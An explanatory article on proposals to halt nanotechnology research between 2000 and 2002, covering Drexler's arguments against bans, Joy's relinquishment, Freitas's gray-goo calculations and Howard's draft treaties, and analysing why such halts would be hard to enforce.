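# Calls for a moratorium on nanotechnology and the problem of enforcing one

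## What was to be halted, and what is a moratorium?

A moratorium on nanotechnology is a proposed halt to some or all work on technology at the scale of atoms and molecules. Between 2000 and the late 2000s, several technologists, arms-control writers and campaign groups called for a halt, some temporary and some permanent. No government declared one. Those calling for a halt did not all want to stop the same thing, because "nanotechnology" referred, and still refers, to two quite different technologies: a proposed kind of factory that no one had built, and a class of powders, coatings and fibres that companies were already selling.

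### Two technologies with one name

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. The U.S. National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates the American government's research in the field, defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), the charity evaluator GiveWell counted carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and microscopes that can image single atoms as nanotechnology in this broad sense, but distinguished them from atomically precise manufacturing, the technology whose risks it wanted to assess.

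That technology was molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by machines that place atoms or molecules under programmed control. GiveWell uses its newer name, atomically precise manufacturing. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to general readers with *Engines of Creation* (1986). In the mature form he later described to GiveWell, a "nanofactory" the size of a desktop machine or larger would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Arrays of tiny devices inside it would guide the molecules into position to build a finished object, following a data file as a 3D printer does. Nobody has built a nanofactory, and GiveWell found little consensus on whether one could be built.

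Nanomaterials are substances whose particles or internal structures measure roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Manufacturers make them with fairly ordinary industrial chemistry and need no such machinery. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, applies the word to any engineered material with structures smaller than 100 nanometres in at least one dimension, whether the particles are loose or fixed inside something larger. Its definition excludes natural particles and those produced by accident, such as diesel soot.

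By 2002 this was an established trade. Automotive catalysts alone accounted for about 11,500 tonnes of nanoparticles. ETC Group, a campaign organisation based in Canada, pointed to sunscreens (some of them for infants), cosmetics and wound dressings, and complained that regulators did not test a nano-sized substance if they had already approved the same substance in larger particles. A less partisan source supports its account of what was on sale. *Consumer Products*, published by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in March 2006, listed 212 nano-products on the market, 31 of them cosmetics.

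Nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing raised different fears. The worry about nanomaterials, familiar from chemicals policy, was that particles might harm the workers who handle them, the people who rub them on their skin or the rivers they wash into. Some people feared that molecular manufacturing could endanger all life on Earth. GiveWell knew of arguments that molecular manufacturing and closely related technologies could cause a global catastrophe, but knew of no such arguments about other kinds of nanotechnology.

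### Assemblers, replicators and gray goo

The fear of catastrophe starts from a machine that Drexler named the assembler. His model was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that reads genetic instructions and links small molecules called amino acids into a protein. A ribosome can only add amino acids to the end of a chain, but an assembler could attach a far wider range of molecules anywhere on the object it was building. Drexler pictured a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, a reader that takes instructions from a molecular tape, and conveyors that supply molecules. Such a machine could build almost anything that is chemically stable, including another assembler if it had materials, energy and a copy of the tape.

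A replicator is any machine or organism that makes copies of itself, so bacteria and rabbits are replicators too. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, uses "self-replication" more narrowly to mean making as exact a copy as possible. It uses "self-reproduction" to mean making imprecise copies whose differences the next generation may inherit. Bacteria self-reproduce in this sense, which is how they evolve. A machine that copied itself exactly could still multiply, but it would not evolve.

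How fast it could multiply is a matter of simple arithmetic. Drexler assumed a replicator of one billion atoms that puts a million atoms in place every second. It copies itself in 1,000 seconds, a little under seventeen minutes, which is about as quick as a bacterium in good conditions. If only the original machine did any copying, there would be 36 new ones after ten hours. But each copy also makes copies, and so the total doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings:

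2 × 2 × 2 × … (36 times) = 2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion machines.

Together, the 68.7 billion replicators would weigh a little over a milligram if every atom in them were as heavy as a carbon atom, and a person could easily overlook them. Thirty more doublings would take eight hours and twenty minutes and bring the total past a tonne. Drexler continued the calculation until the machines outweighed the Earth, in less than two days, but added that the bottle of chemicals in which he had imagined them would have run dry long before. The calculation shows that growth by copying can stay negligible for most of a day and then become enormous within hours, for as long as materials and energy last. It does not predict anything about the Earth or show whether anyone could build such a machine.

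In the gray goo scenario, replicators do not run out of raw material soon enough because they can use the living world as their supply. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to feed on almost anything, that would spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The phrase was a reminder that something could win an evolutionary contest and still be worth less than a species of crabgrass, not a claim that the replicators would have to be gray or gooey. Robert Freitas, a researcher in nanomedicine, preferred the term "global ecophagy", roughly the eating of the environment. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) described robots that function on their own in nature and convert biomass into replicas of themselves.

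Gray goo therefore requires machines that not only copy themselves but also find their own materials and energy outdoors and keep working without anyone in control. A nanofactory on a bench, fed with prepared chemicals, would do neither of the latter, but it could still be a replicator, because it could build another nanofactory. In his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed production systems that could double their own stock of equipment in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. By 2015 he was telling GiveWell that gray goo could not arise by accident and that somebody would have to design it deliberately. He thought other dangers were more likely and closer in time. GiveWell's own account ranks weapons high among these, because a state or a small group with nanofactories could produce them quickly and cheaply from a very small manufacturing base.

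A halt to "self-replicating nanotechnology" could cover only machines able to survive in the wild, or every factory able to make another factory. Drexler made the boundary even harder to draw in 1986, when he wrote that with the right design a replicator would differ from an ordinary assembler system only in its programming.

### Moratorium, ban, relinquishment and regulation

People use words like "ban" and "moratorium" loosely, but the differences matter when somebody has to write the rule. If a government became worried about a sunscreen containing titanium dioxide nanoparticles, it could regulate the product, ban it or impose a moratorium. Under ordinary regulation, the company could keep selling the sunscreen if it met certain conditions, such as submitting test results or printing a warning on the label. A ban would stop sales with no planned end, and the company could resume them only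 if the law were changed. A moratorium would also stop sales, but only for a set time, such as two years, or until a stated condition was met, such as toxicologists agreeing on a safety test and the sunscreen passing it.

Much depends on the condition for ending the moratorium. A date is easy to check, but it can arrive before anyone has learned anything new, and then the argument over the halt starts again. "Until the product is safe" seems more sensible because it ties the halt to evidence, but somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. If the rule names neither a test nor a judge, the moratorium can last for decades and in effect become a ban.

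Scope can cause a similar problem, because a moratorium on laboratory work may stop the research that would allow the government to lift it. A moratorium on sales leaves toxicologists free to study the particles. Proposals also differ in whom they bind. A parliament can impose a halt by law within its own country, several states can agree on one by treaty, and researchers can promise one another to stop.

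Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment" in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for *Wired* about the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy (2000) wanted people to leave the most dangerous inventions unmade, which would mean "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", as quoted in a press report on the website of IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy. Relinquishment would stop research that might one day lead to a dangerous product, whereas a ban on nano-sunscreen would still let anyone study the chemistry of titanium dioxide. The word also suggests giving something up rather than putting it aside for a few years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the opposite side within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were coming in any case and called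 for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, a position close to ordinary regulation.

### The four parts of credible enforcement

Any of these rules can fail because people break it. Enforcement is credible when someone tempted to break a rule has good reason to expect no net benefit from doing so. This requires a definable line between what the rule allows and forbids, a good chance of detecting a breach in time, a penalty that outweighs the gain, and someone able and willing to impose the penalty.

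A fishing closure has all four when it works. Suppose a government closes a bay to cod fishing from February to April, while the cod spawn. This is itself a moratorium, with an end date. The chart and the calendar define the line, so a skipper with cod nets out inside the marked area on 10 March knows the boat is in breach. The fisheries agency detects breaches with patrol boats, satellite trackers on the larger vessels and inspectors on the quay. The equivalent in arms control is verification, the means by which the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Detection also has to be timely, because an inspector who discovers the March breach in June can still fine the owner, but the cod caught in March will not have spawned.

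The penalty has to be large enough to allow for the breaches that nobody notices. If *G* is what the skipper gains from a night's illegal fishing, *p* the chance that the agency detects him, and *L* everything he loses when it does, including the catch, then a skipper who thinks only of money will stay in port when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

A harsh penalty can make up for weak detection only up to a point. If the night's catch is worth €10,000 and the agency detects one illegal trip in ten, the loss from being caught has to exceed €100,000 to deter the skipper. If the agency detects only one trip in a hundred, the loss has to exceed €1 million. That may be more than the skipper owns, in which case a heavier fine adds no deterrence because he could never pay it.

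The fourth part is the easiest to overlook because it enters the formula only through *p* and *L*. The agency needs boats and fuel, and it also needs a minister who will let it seize a trawler from a harbour town in an election year. If the trawler flies a neighbouring country's flag, the government has to decide whether protecting the cod is worth a diplomatic quarrel, and skippers from that country will guess what it will decide.

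Nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing raise different problems under these four headings. A halt to nanomaterials would have applied to goods already on sale and to identifiable companies, in countries that already had regulators for chemicals, cosmetics and medicines. The machine needed for molecular manufacturing did not exist, so a halt would have had to apply to any laboratory or government in the world that might be the first to build it.

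## Why did Eric Drexler, who raised the danger, think a ban would fail?

Fourteen years before Joy's article, Drexler described the damage that replicating assemblers could do in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, and he opened chapter 12 by asking how people might stop the research leading to them. He considered restraint by individual researchers, suppression within one country or alliance, a worldwide agreement, and military force. He expected all of these to fail, and he thought partial success could be worse than none. Chapter 12 also covers artificial intelligence, because he believed it raised the same problem.

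Besides gray goo, Drexler feared that the first state to build assemblers might gain a decisive military force within days, because assemblers could multiply quickly and then produce weapons that engineers had designed in advance. He called whoever built assemblers first the "leading force" and expected one government, or a group of them, to control it. An oppressive state in that position could fill its territory with miniature surveillance devices. It would also no longer need its people as workers, and Drexler thought it might then kill them. He therefore judged every proposal for a halt partly by who would be ahead if some countries obeyed it and others did not.

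### Restraint by individuals and by single countries

Drexler discussed personal restraint in only a few lines. He argued that any scientist can refuse to work on assemblers, but most people already don't work on them because they aren't scientists, and in a diverse world somebody else will continue the work.

Drexler gave more attention to local suppression, meaning lobbying for laws against certain kinds of research. This might work in a city, a country or an alliance, but only where the public had the power to get such laws passed. The democracies would therefore stop, and a more repressive state would become the leading force. Drexler compared this with unilateral nuclear disarmament, which he thought made some sense. A nuclear-armed enemy can destroy cities but cannot use its bombs to govern the people in them, so a disarmed population could still resist an occupation. He wrote that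 even "a nation of Gandhis" would have no defence against an occupier with assemblers.

Shutting down assembler research in one country does not make that country any safer from assemblers built abroad. Drexler could still see why people would favour local suppression, since closing a polluting factory makes a town's air cleaner whatever happens in other towns. He also thought a campaign against the research would do harm even if it achieved nothing, because it would use up activists' energy and set them against the researchers who shared their worries.

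### A worldwide ban

Drexler found a verifiable, worldwide ban more promising. He said a similar strategy might have a chance with nuclear weapons, but gave two reasons why nanotechnology would be harder to ban.

Nobody could say where forbidden work would begin, because modern biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps. A treaty on nuclear weapons can name the particular isotopes of rare metals that they need (isotopes are forms of an element that differ in the weight of their atoms), and few other activities require those isotopes in quantity. Drexler expected engineers to build the first crude assemblers with protein machines, but chemists design proteins for many other purposes. A laboratory might make a protein that grips a drug molecule, then one that joins two molecules, and then a cluster of proteins that joins a series of molecules in a chosen order. The third is much closer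 to an assembler than the first, but no step is obviously the one to forbid. Each step would also bring medical, military or economic benefits, so each government would have a reason to ask for the ban to start at a slightly later step.

Inspectors could not find the work either. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, so a country that cheats on a nuclear treaty can hide only a limited force. Nuclear inspections are useful even if they miss a few bombs, because those would not overturn the balance against a country that had thousands. Dangerous replicators would be microscopic, and Drexler thought a single speck made of ordinary elements could be enough to destroy all life. An inspection system that missed one laboratory in a hundred might therefore give no protection. In the long run, nobody could rule out a hacker doing the work in a basement. He concluded that negotiating and enforcing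 a ban would be "almost impossible".

These objections match two of the requirements for credible enforcement, a clear definition of what is banned and a good chance of detecting a breach in time. Drexler said little about penalties, presumably because they are no use against a breach that nobody can define or find.

A few pages later, however, he conceded that verification might be possible if each side's experts constantly inspected the other side's laboratories, which would require them to work as closely as full partners. If rivals could accept that, they might as well develop the technology together, and Drexler thought cooperation would be no harder to negotiate than arms control. A joint project would create work for laboratories instead of taking it away, and engineers from both sides could communicate through mathematics and diagrams. But he did not think cooperation alone would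 make anyone safe, because two equally powerful sides could each still have a reason to attack first, like two gunmen with drawn weapons.

### Suppression by force

If other countries could hide their laboratories, military threats would not be enough to stop them. One power would have to conquer and occupy its rivals, some of them armed with nuclear weapons. The world would then have to trust the conqueror, a major technological power with a record of using force, to give up its own research and keep watch everywhere indefinitely. If its watch ever lapsed, somebody could secretly develop dangerous replicators after the conqueror had prevented open work on defences.

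Drexler had reached a similar conclusion about policing in chapter 11. He argued that only universal surveillance "on a totalitarian scale" could prevent independent development indefinitely, and he thought such surveillance would be about as dangerous as the development it was meant to prevent.

### Keeping the lead and buying time

Drexler rejected a halt but did not recommend an all-out race. He thought a secret Western programme would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret, and that the Soviet leadership might attack before it was finished. He wanted the democracies to keep a lead large enough to let them be careful, and to use the time to build defences. They would need it because a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system able to stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system.

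As part of this plan, Drexler wanted opponents of the technology to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay", postponing particular threats until people were ready for them. He did not say which projects they should choose or who would decide that the world was ready. Still, a halt that lasts until defences exist is a conditional moratorium, so he objected to stopping the whole field but accepted stopping parts of it.

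Much of the plan relied on machines meant to make people less eager for dangerous assemblers. A *limited assembler* would build only what its makers had programmed it to build. It would copy itself a fixed number of times or not at all, and nobody could reprogram it without special tools that only other assemblers could make. People could then have cheap houses, cars and computers without owning a machine able to produce weapons. Drexler hoped this would leave outsiders with little scientific or economic reason to develop their own assemblers.

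Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers that they could program freely. Drexler proposed giving them a *sealed assembler laboratory*, a thumb-sized device that plugs into a computer. Its working space would be no wider than a human hair but would hold millions of assemblers. The user would build things on a screen while the device carried out the same operations on real molecules. Layers of sensors, a small demolition charge and a strong shell of diamond composite would surround the working space. If the sensors detected anything breaking in or out, they would set off the charge and destroy the contents. Only information could leave the laboratory, but once the public had reviewed a design for safety, limited assemblers could manufacture it outside.

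Drexler also suggested that the leading force destroy its records of how it had made the first assemblers, so that others could not easily copy the method. He described all of these measures as ways to delay the danger. He expected that someone would eventually build a dangerous replicator, and he proposed *active shields* to defend against it.

An active shield is an automated defence that can protect people without threatening anyone. Drexler gave the example of an automatic defence in space that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side had launched them, and would not take day-to-day orders from any general. It would use weapons technology, but he did not count it as a weapons system because neither side could attack with it. A shield against replicators would consist of nanomachines that worked somewhat like white blood cells. To develop it, engineers and hobbyists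 would compete inside sealed laboratories, some designing replicators and others designing defences. Automated engineering systems would compete too, and if they worked a million times faster than people, they would do a million years of design work in one year.

Drexler's main evidence that shields could work was that molecular defences inside living things still hold off molecular invaders after a billion years of competition, with the defender having the advantage of fighting on home ground. This is weaker support than he needed, because when an immune system fails, an animal dies but its species usually survives, whereas a shield around the Earth would have only one biosphere to protect. Drexler admitted that immune failures had been common in nature, and that nobody could yet accurately describe either the threats or the shields. Joy later objected that the shields themselves would be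 dangerous.

### How well the argument holds

Drexler wrote in 1986 for citizens of democracies facing the Soviet Union, and he assumed that the democracies were ahead. The Soviet Union has since collapsed, but his argument against local suppression still applies if even one capable state outside the ban is reasonably close to success. In the late 1990s, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland accepted Drexler's basic account of assemblers in a conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, but he saw no race to build them and thought that no country was even close. If he was right, a country that suspended the work then would have had years before another could take the lead, and it could have resumed if others refused to follow.

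Gubrud doubted that anyone would gain the comfortable lead that Drexler's plan required. He expected a race to begin once assemblers seemed perhaps five years away, with the United States, Japan and Europe in front and countries such as Russia, China and India joining in. Developing assemblers a few years before the others would be very expensive, and the countries behind would be hurrying to catch up. He thought several countries would most likely succeed at about the same time.

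Other premises depend on very fast copying. Drexler rejected a balance of power because a lag of a single day could be fatal. Suppose two rivals have the same equipment, and each doubles its stock every 10,000 seconds, the upper end of the range he later proposed in *Nanosystems*. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one that starts a day early completes 8.64 extra doublings:

2^8.64 ≈ 400.

If replicators double about every 2.8 hours, a side with a one-day head start has about 400 times as much equipment as its rival, provided that neither has run short of materials or energy. If they double every week, the same head start gives an advantage of only about 10 per cent, and if they double every thirty days, about 2 per cent. The argument about hidden laboratories also depends partly on speed. If replicators multiplied slowly, a secret stock would take months to become a military threat, and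 inspectors would have that long to find it.

Gubrud thought replication might eventually take as little as fifteen minutes, and he agreed that this would make an arms race extremely unstable. But early systems would probably be slower. They might need vats of fluid, specialised raw materials and a lot of energy, and a serious development programme would cost billions of dollars. Inspectors are much more likely to find such a programme than a microscopic machine.

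Drexler told the democracies that they could not achieve a breakthrough in secret, because too many people would be involved for too long. Yet he also argued that no inspector could be sure of finding a laboratory close to a breakthrough. Both claims can be true, because a closed society may keep secrets that an open one cannot, and foreign spies may learn that a programme exists without learning how near it is to success. But together they suggest that the first assembler would be much easier to detect than the thousandth copy. A halt would have its best chance before anyone had built an assembler, and the basement hacker would be a problem only afterwards.

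Whether a ban would fail also depends on what it forbids. Gubrud accepted that an outright ban on using assemblers to make weapons was easy to dismiss as unverifiable. But he thought governments could verify a promise not to produce weapons in huge quantities or prepare factories for them, by letting treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory. He believed such a regime would be easier to establish in peacetime than during an arms race, and that it might collapse in a serious crisis. If a country with advanced systems could complete a build-up in a day, as his own figures suggest, its partners might detect the breach and still be too late to respond. A limit on large arsenals also wouldn't address the single deadly speck that Drexler described.

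His trust in the leading force is harder to defend. Drexler asked his readers to pretend that "we (the good guys, attempting to be wise)" could set its policy. In chapter 11 he expected the leading force to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time, and to use it if necessary to keep opponents from catching up. In chapter 12 he rejected conquest, partly because nobody could trust the conqueror, and advised the democracies not to threaten any government's control of its own territory. It is difficult to see how the leading force could prevent every rival from developing assemblers without threatening that control. He relied on institutions with checks and balances, open to public scrutiny and slow to change their aims. He observed that people already live with democratic governments able to blast continents, but this might not reassure a rival government.

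The argument that there is no natural stopping line would hold even if replicators were slow and governments friendly, because it comes from the way chemistry develops. Negotiators can still choose an artificial line, as legislators do when they set a speed limit, and Drexler's own plan needed several. Somebody would have to separate limited assemblers from unlimited ones and decide which designs could leave the sealed laboratories. His plan restricted the release of designs rather than research. That kind of limit is easier to define, but it still requires an authority with power over everyone who has an assembler.

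### What Drexler said later

Drexler returned to regulation in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book written with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. The three proposed rules loose enough to cause legitimate researchers little trouble, because they thought very tight rules would push people into working underground. Regulators would divide nanomachines into experimental devices, which would stay in sealed laboratories, and approved products, which anyone could buy. Neither the products nor the limited assemblers that made them could copy themselves. The book quotes Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist interested in molecular manufacturing, who thought that self-replicating systems needed their own regulation and that other devices did not. A treaty might use an artificial line of this kind, but Drexler and his co-authors still assumed that someone would eventually escape both regulation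 and arms control. They saw the rules chiefly as a way to gain time, ideally several decades, for building defences.

By 2004 Drexler regarded gray goo as a distraction. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, had just published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines and would be simpler and more efficient without them, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator required. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that he should have described desktop factories sooner, and pictured one as a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He also regretted the catchy name. He complained that scientists anxious to distance their own work from gray goo had denied that molecular manufacturing was possible at all. The chemist Richard Smalley was the best-known advocate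 of that view.

This was only a partial change of view. Even in 1986 Drexler had thought that careful engineers could easily make replicators that were unable to run wild, for instance by making them depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. In 2004 he still held that physical law permits runaway replication, but he now said the chief danger was the deliberate use of powerful technology in a world of economic and strategic competition. That weakens the case for halting research to prevent an accident, but the rivalry that had made him think a halt would fail remains. It also makes a narrow ban easier to write, because if useful factories don't need machines that copy themselves in the wild, a treaty could forbid those machines and still allow the factories. Inspectors would still have to find the forbidden machines.

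Drexler has since changed his mind about relying on a lead, at least for artificial intelligence. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, written some forty years after *Engines of Creation*, he argued that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race and that betting on dominance would put everyone's survival at risk. He still wanted defences strong enough to make attack pointless, but he now expected rivals to verify that each other's systems were defensive. He explained the method, "structured transparency", in a July 2024 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. Rivals would agree on what information to reveal and protect the rest with tools such as automatic redaction and time-limited access. If that worked, verification would no longer require the constant, intimate inspection he had described in 1986.

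Drexler also thought in 1986 that AI software was too intangible for inspectors to find. An Oxford report of July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. Data centres, like nuclear reactors, are large and hard to hide. But until somebody works out how to do molecular manufacturing, inspectors would not know what kind of building to look for.

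## Who asked for a halt to self-replicating nanotechnology, and how were they answered?

Between April 2000 and the summer of 2002, a computer scientist, a nanomedicine researcher and the editor of a disarmament journal each proposed a halt to work that might lead to self-replicating machines. The proposals ranged from a ban on one kind of machine to a ban on all nanotechnology. Most critics agreed the danger might be real but doubted that a halt would make anyone safer.

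### Giving up the knowledge

Bill Joy read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, and it left him calm about the future. Physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy expected these circuits to be so profitable that they would draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

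Bill Joy feared assemblers, engineered organisms and intelligent robots more than the weapons of the twentieth century because they could copy themselves and far more people could get hold of them. Like Drexler, he expected that one person or a small group might eventually do enormous damage without a large plant or rare materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He wanted research to stop before it produced the knowledge, since anyone can copy an idea once it exists.

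Drexler had hoped that active shields would deal with dangerous replicators. Joy compared them with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. He quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who believed that the technology needed for a complete missile defence would also produce weapons far worse than missiles. Joy thought a nanotechnological shield would be dangerous too, because it would act as an immune system for the biosphere, and immune systems sometimes attack the body they belong to. A shield might, for example, mistake soil bacteria for replicators and destroy them everywhere. He also thought nobody could build shields in time. He asserted that nothing could prevent a shield from going wrong, and didn't estimate how likely this was, though even a small chance of failure matters in a system that covers the whole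 Earth.

Joy never said which experiments should stop. He thought people would understand what to relinquish once they had agreed, as a species, on what they wanted. Governments, companies and individual scientists would all have had to take part. He set no end date or condition for resuming, so he was proposing a ban rather than a moratorium.

Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult, but did not think it impossible. In 1945, civilian and military nuclear work had been reasonably easy to separate, and monitors could measure the radioactivity from a bomb test. The new technologies have no such division between civilian and military work, and companies were developing them for profit. Joy argued that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work, so companies would have to be far more open. If an inspector visited a factory whose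 equipment could make either molecular circuits or parts for a replicator, the company could prove its innocence only by showing exactly what it made, which might be its most valuable secret. Joy therefore wanted new forms of protection for intellectual property. He did not describe them, but patents already do something similar by giving an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention.

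Joy wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale". It would have to cover computer networks as well as buildings, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. However, the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and no means of enforcement, so there was no working system to enlarge. Joy's account of the danger also makes verification look harder than he suggested. If people need only knowledge and not a large plant, inspectors have few places to visit and would have to watch what people read and design.

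Joy also asked scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if they suffered for it. He was responding to Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and who, fifty years after Hiroshima, had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Whistleblowers can sometimes detect what inspectors miss, since a chemist who works in a laboratory every day may know the purpose of a reaction that a visitor would not recognize. But the chemist needs to know what counts as a violation, which Joy had not defined, and someone working alone has no colleagues to report him.

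Joy's immediate request was more modest than his long-term aim. He had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists and others had discussed arms control since 1957, but he offered no draft law or treaty.

### Stopping only the machines that forage

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, published the same month, Freitas (2000) tried to calculate how quickly gray goo could consume the living world and whether anyone would notice in time. The smallest replicator he considered plausible had about 70 million atoms and took at least 100 seconds to copy itself. A single replicator would need about 109 doublings to turn all the carbon in living things into replicators, which would take about three hours at 100 seconds per doubling.

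Freitas then looked for anything that would slow the process. Wind would take about a month to spread replicators around the world from a single site, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to forty minutes. Existing nanomachine designs also used a good deal of sulphur, which is so scarce in living things and rocks that gathering enough might make a replicator take up to 41 times longer to copy itself.

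Heat was a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules, and he put the total mass of living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Converting all of it would therefore release roughly

5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ J/kg = 5 × 10²³ joules.

The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space. In Freitas's model, a planet about 4°C warmer radiates roughly 10¹⁶ watts more, and at that rate it needs 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about nineteen months (Freitas gave about twenty), to lose the extra heat. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter, and satellites would detect them sooner. Freitas concluded that every scenario he had examined seemed to allow early detection if people kept watch.

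This conclusion depends heavily on the machines being inefficient. Drexler had suggested that molecular manufacturing might eventually release only 0.1 million joules per kilogram, a thousandth of what Freitas assumed. With that figure, the same calculation gives about fourteen hours instead of twenty months. Freitas included the lower figure in his results, but he knew of no design that could achieve it. He also thought early machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than natural enzymes, which have had a very long time to evolve.

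Some of Freitas's other scenarios left less time to respond. Solar-powered replicators floating in the air might block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2 days, so people who noticed them only when the sun dimmed would have about three and a half hours. Freitas thought better dust monitors could detect the machines much earlier. He imagined defending against them with robots that could not copy themselves, launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites and trailing a fine net through the atmosphere. An attacker might also let replicators multiply unnoticed, then order them all to stop copying and start destroying. By then the defenders would have lost most of their advantages, and their success would depend on what they had prepared beforehand.

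Freitas called for "an immediate international moratorium on all artificial life experiments implemented as nonbiological hardware". He defined artificial life as "autonomous foraging replicators", which would have covered gray goo but not a nanofactory fed with prepared chemicals. He exempted purely biological experiments, because American guidelines on genetic engineering already covered them and other countries tacitly accepted those guidelines. He also exempted computer simulations, which he considered essential preparation. Engineers who wanted machines to copy themselves could use safer designs such as the "broadcast architecture", in which a machine receives its instructions from an outside transmitter and cannot continue if someone turns the transmitter off.

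This gave negotiators a much clearer line than Joy had offered. But Freitas, who called the halt a moratorium, named no end date or condition for lifting it and did not say which body should impose it. He wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, sampling of soil, sea and air as the technology developed, and a long research programme on defences. The satellites might detect escaped replicators, but a few grams of them in a sealed laboratory would not create a hot spot. He proposed no inspections to detect a forbidden experiment before something went wrong.

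Some enthusiasts for the technology disliked the proposal. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers into a debate that had too often dealt in generalities, but he had several concerns about the paper. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a contributor to the same online discussion asked why anyone should draw attention to the field now and risk "a media brouhaha and a ban on all nanotechnology". The contributor also challenged the calculation for airborne replicators, in which a single broken chemical bond was enough to disable a machine. Because of this assumption, Freitas had to give each machine a thick shield against ultraviolet light, which made it larger and slower to copy. A sturdier machine could carry a thinner shield and multiply faster, leaving defenders even less time.

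### Regulate or abolish

Howard wrote *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002) as an arms-control specialist. He thought nanotechnology would first trouble arms control by making chemical and biological weapons more dangerous, so his case did not depend on gray goo. He also worried about rivalry between armed forces. The US government's nanotechnology programme had $604.4 million for 2002, including $180 million for the Department of Defense. None of this money was specifically for new weapons. But the US Army had given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a $50 million contract to develop protective uniforms for soldiers, and Howard pointed out that an adversary cannot easily tell defensive research from preparation for an attack.

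Howard believed that governments had to choose between regulation and abolition. They could allow peaceful work and forbid weapons if the danger came from what other people might do with the technology, but they would have to stop all work on it if the danger came from the technology itself. He wrote a draft treaty for each policy and presented both as sketches to start a debate.

Version A adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, often with only a few words changed. It would allow any country to explore and engineer matter at the molecular scale for peaceful purposes. Countries would promise not to develop, test or deploy any nanotechnological weapons, though military staff could still do peaceful research. Each government would have to authorise and supervise the work of its companies and pay for damage their products caused in other countries. It would also report, as far as practicable,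 where its laboratories were, what they were doing and what they had found. All facilities would be open, with reasonable notice, to visitors from other member countries that opened theirs in return.

The Outer Space Treaty applies these rules on visits to Moon bases, which would be few and hard to move before inspectors arrived. A nanotechnology laboratory could be in any of thousands of rooms, and reasonable notice might give its staff time to clear the benches. Howard recognised that a nanotechnology treaty would have to cover far more facilities and suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Version A has no central inspectorate and no penalties for countries that break it.

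Version B would ban nanotechnology indefinitely. Countries could not engage in, support or encourage any work "involving or relating to" the nanotechnological engineering of atoms and molecules. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run a worldwide verification system and certify that each country was meeting its obligations. Member countries would have to report any suspected activity to it at once. It could carry out challenge inspections, which are requested because of a suspicion, at former nanotechnology laboratories and unmonitored sites. Countries could complain about malicious requests. If a government failed to enforce the ban, the organisation would meet immediately to consider action and could refer the case to the United Nations Security Council.

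Of these proposals, Version B comes closest to having every part of credible enforcement. It has inspectors and a body that can act on what they find, although the Security Council's permanent members could veto any action against themselves. Howard left the details of the inspections to an annex he did not write. Defining what the treaty bans is a harder problem. He began his article with a dictionary definition that covers any technology working at less than 100 nanometres, and by that standard the ban would have applied to the catalysts already fitted in cars. The draft sets no boundary between ordinary chemistry and nanotechnological engineering. Howard accepted that if people should leave the inside of the atom undisturbed, the logical next step was to abolish nuclear energy and nuclear research too.

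He did not expect negotiations soon. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had listed new types of weapons of mass destruction as a possible subject since 1978, but it was deadlocked. He also thought that governments could not write sensible controls until they knew what the technology would do, and that by then it might be too late to control it.

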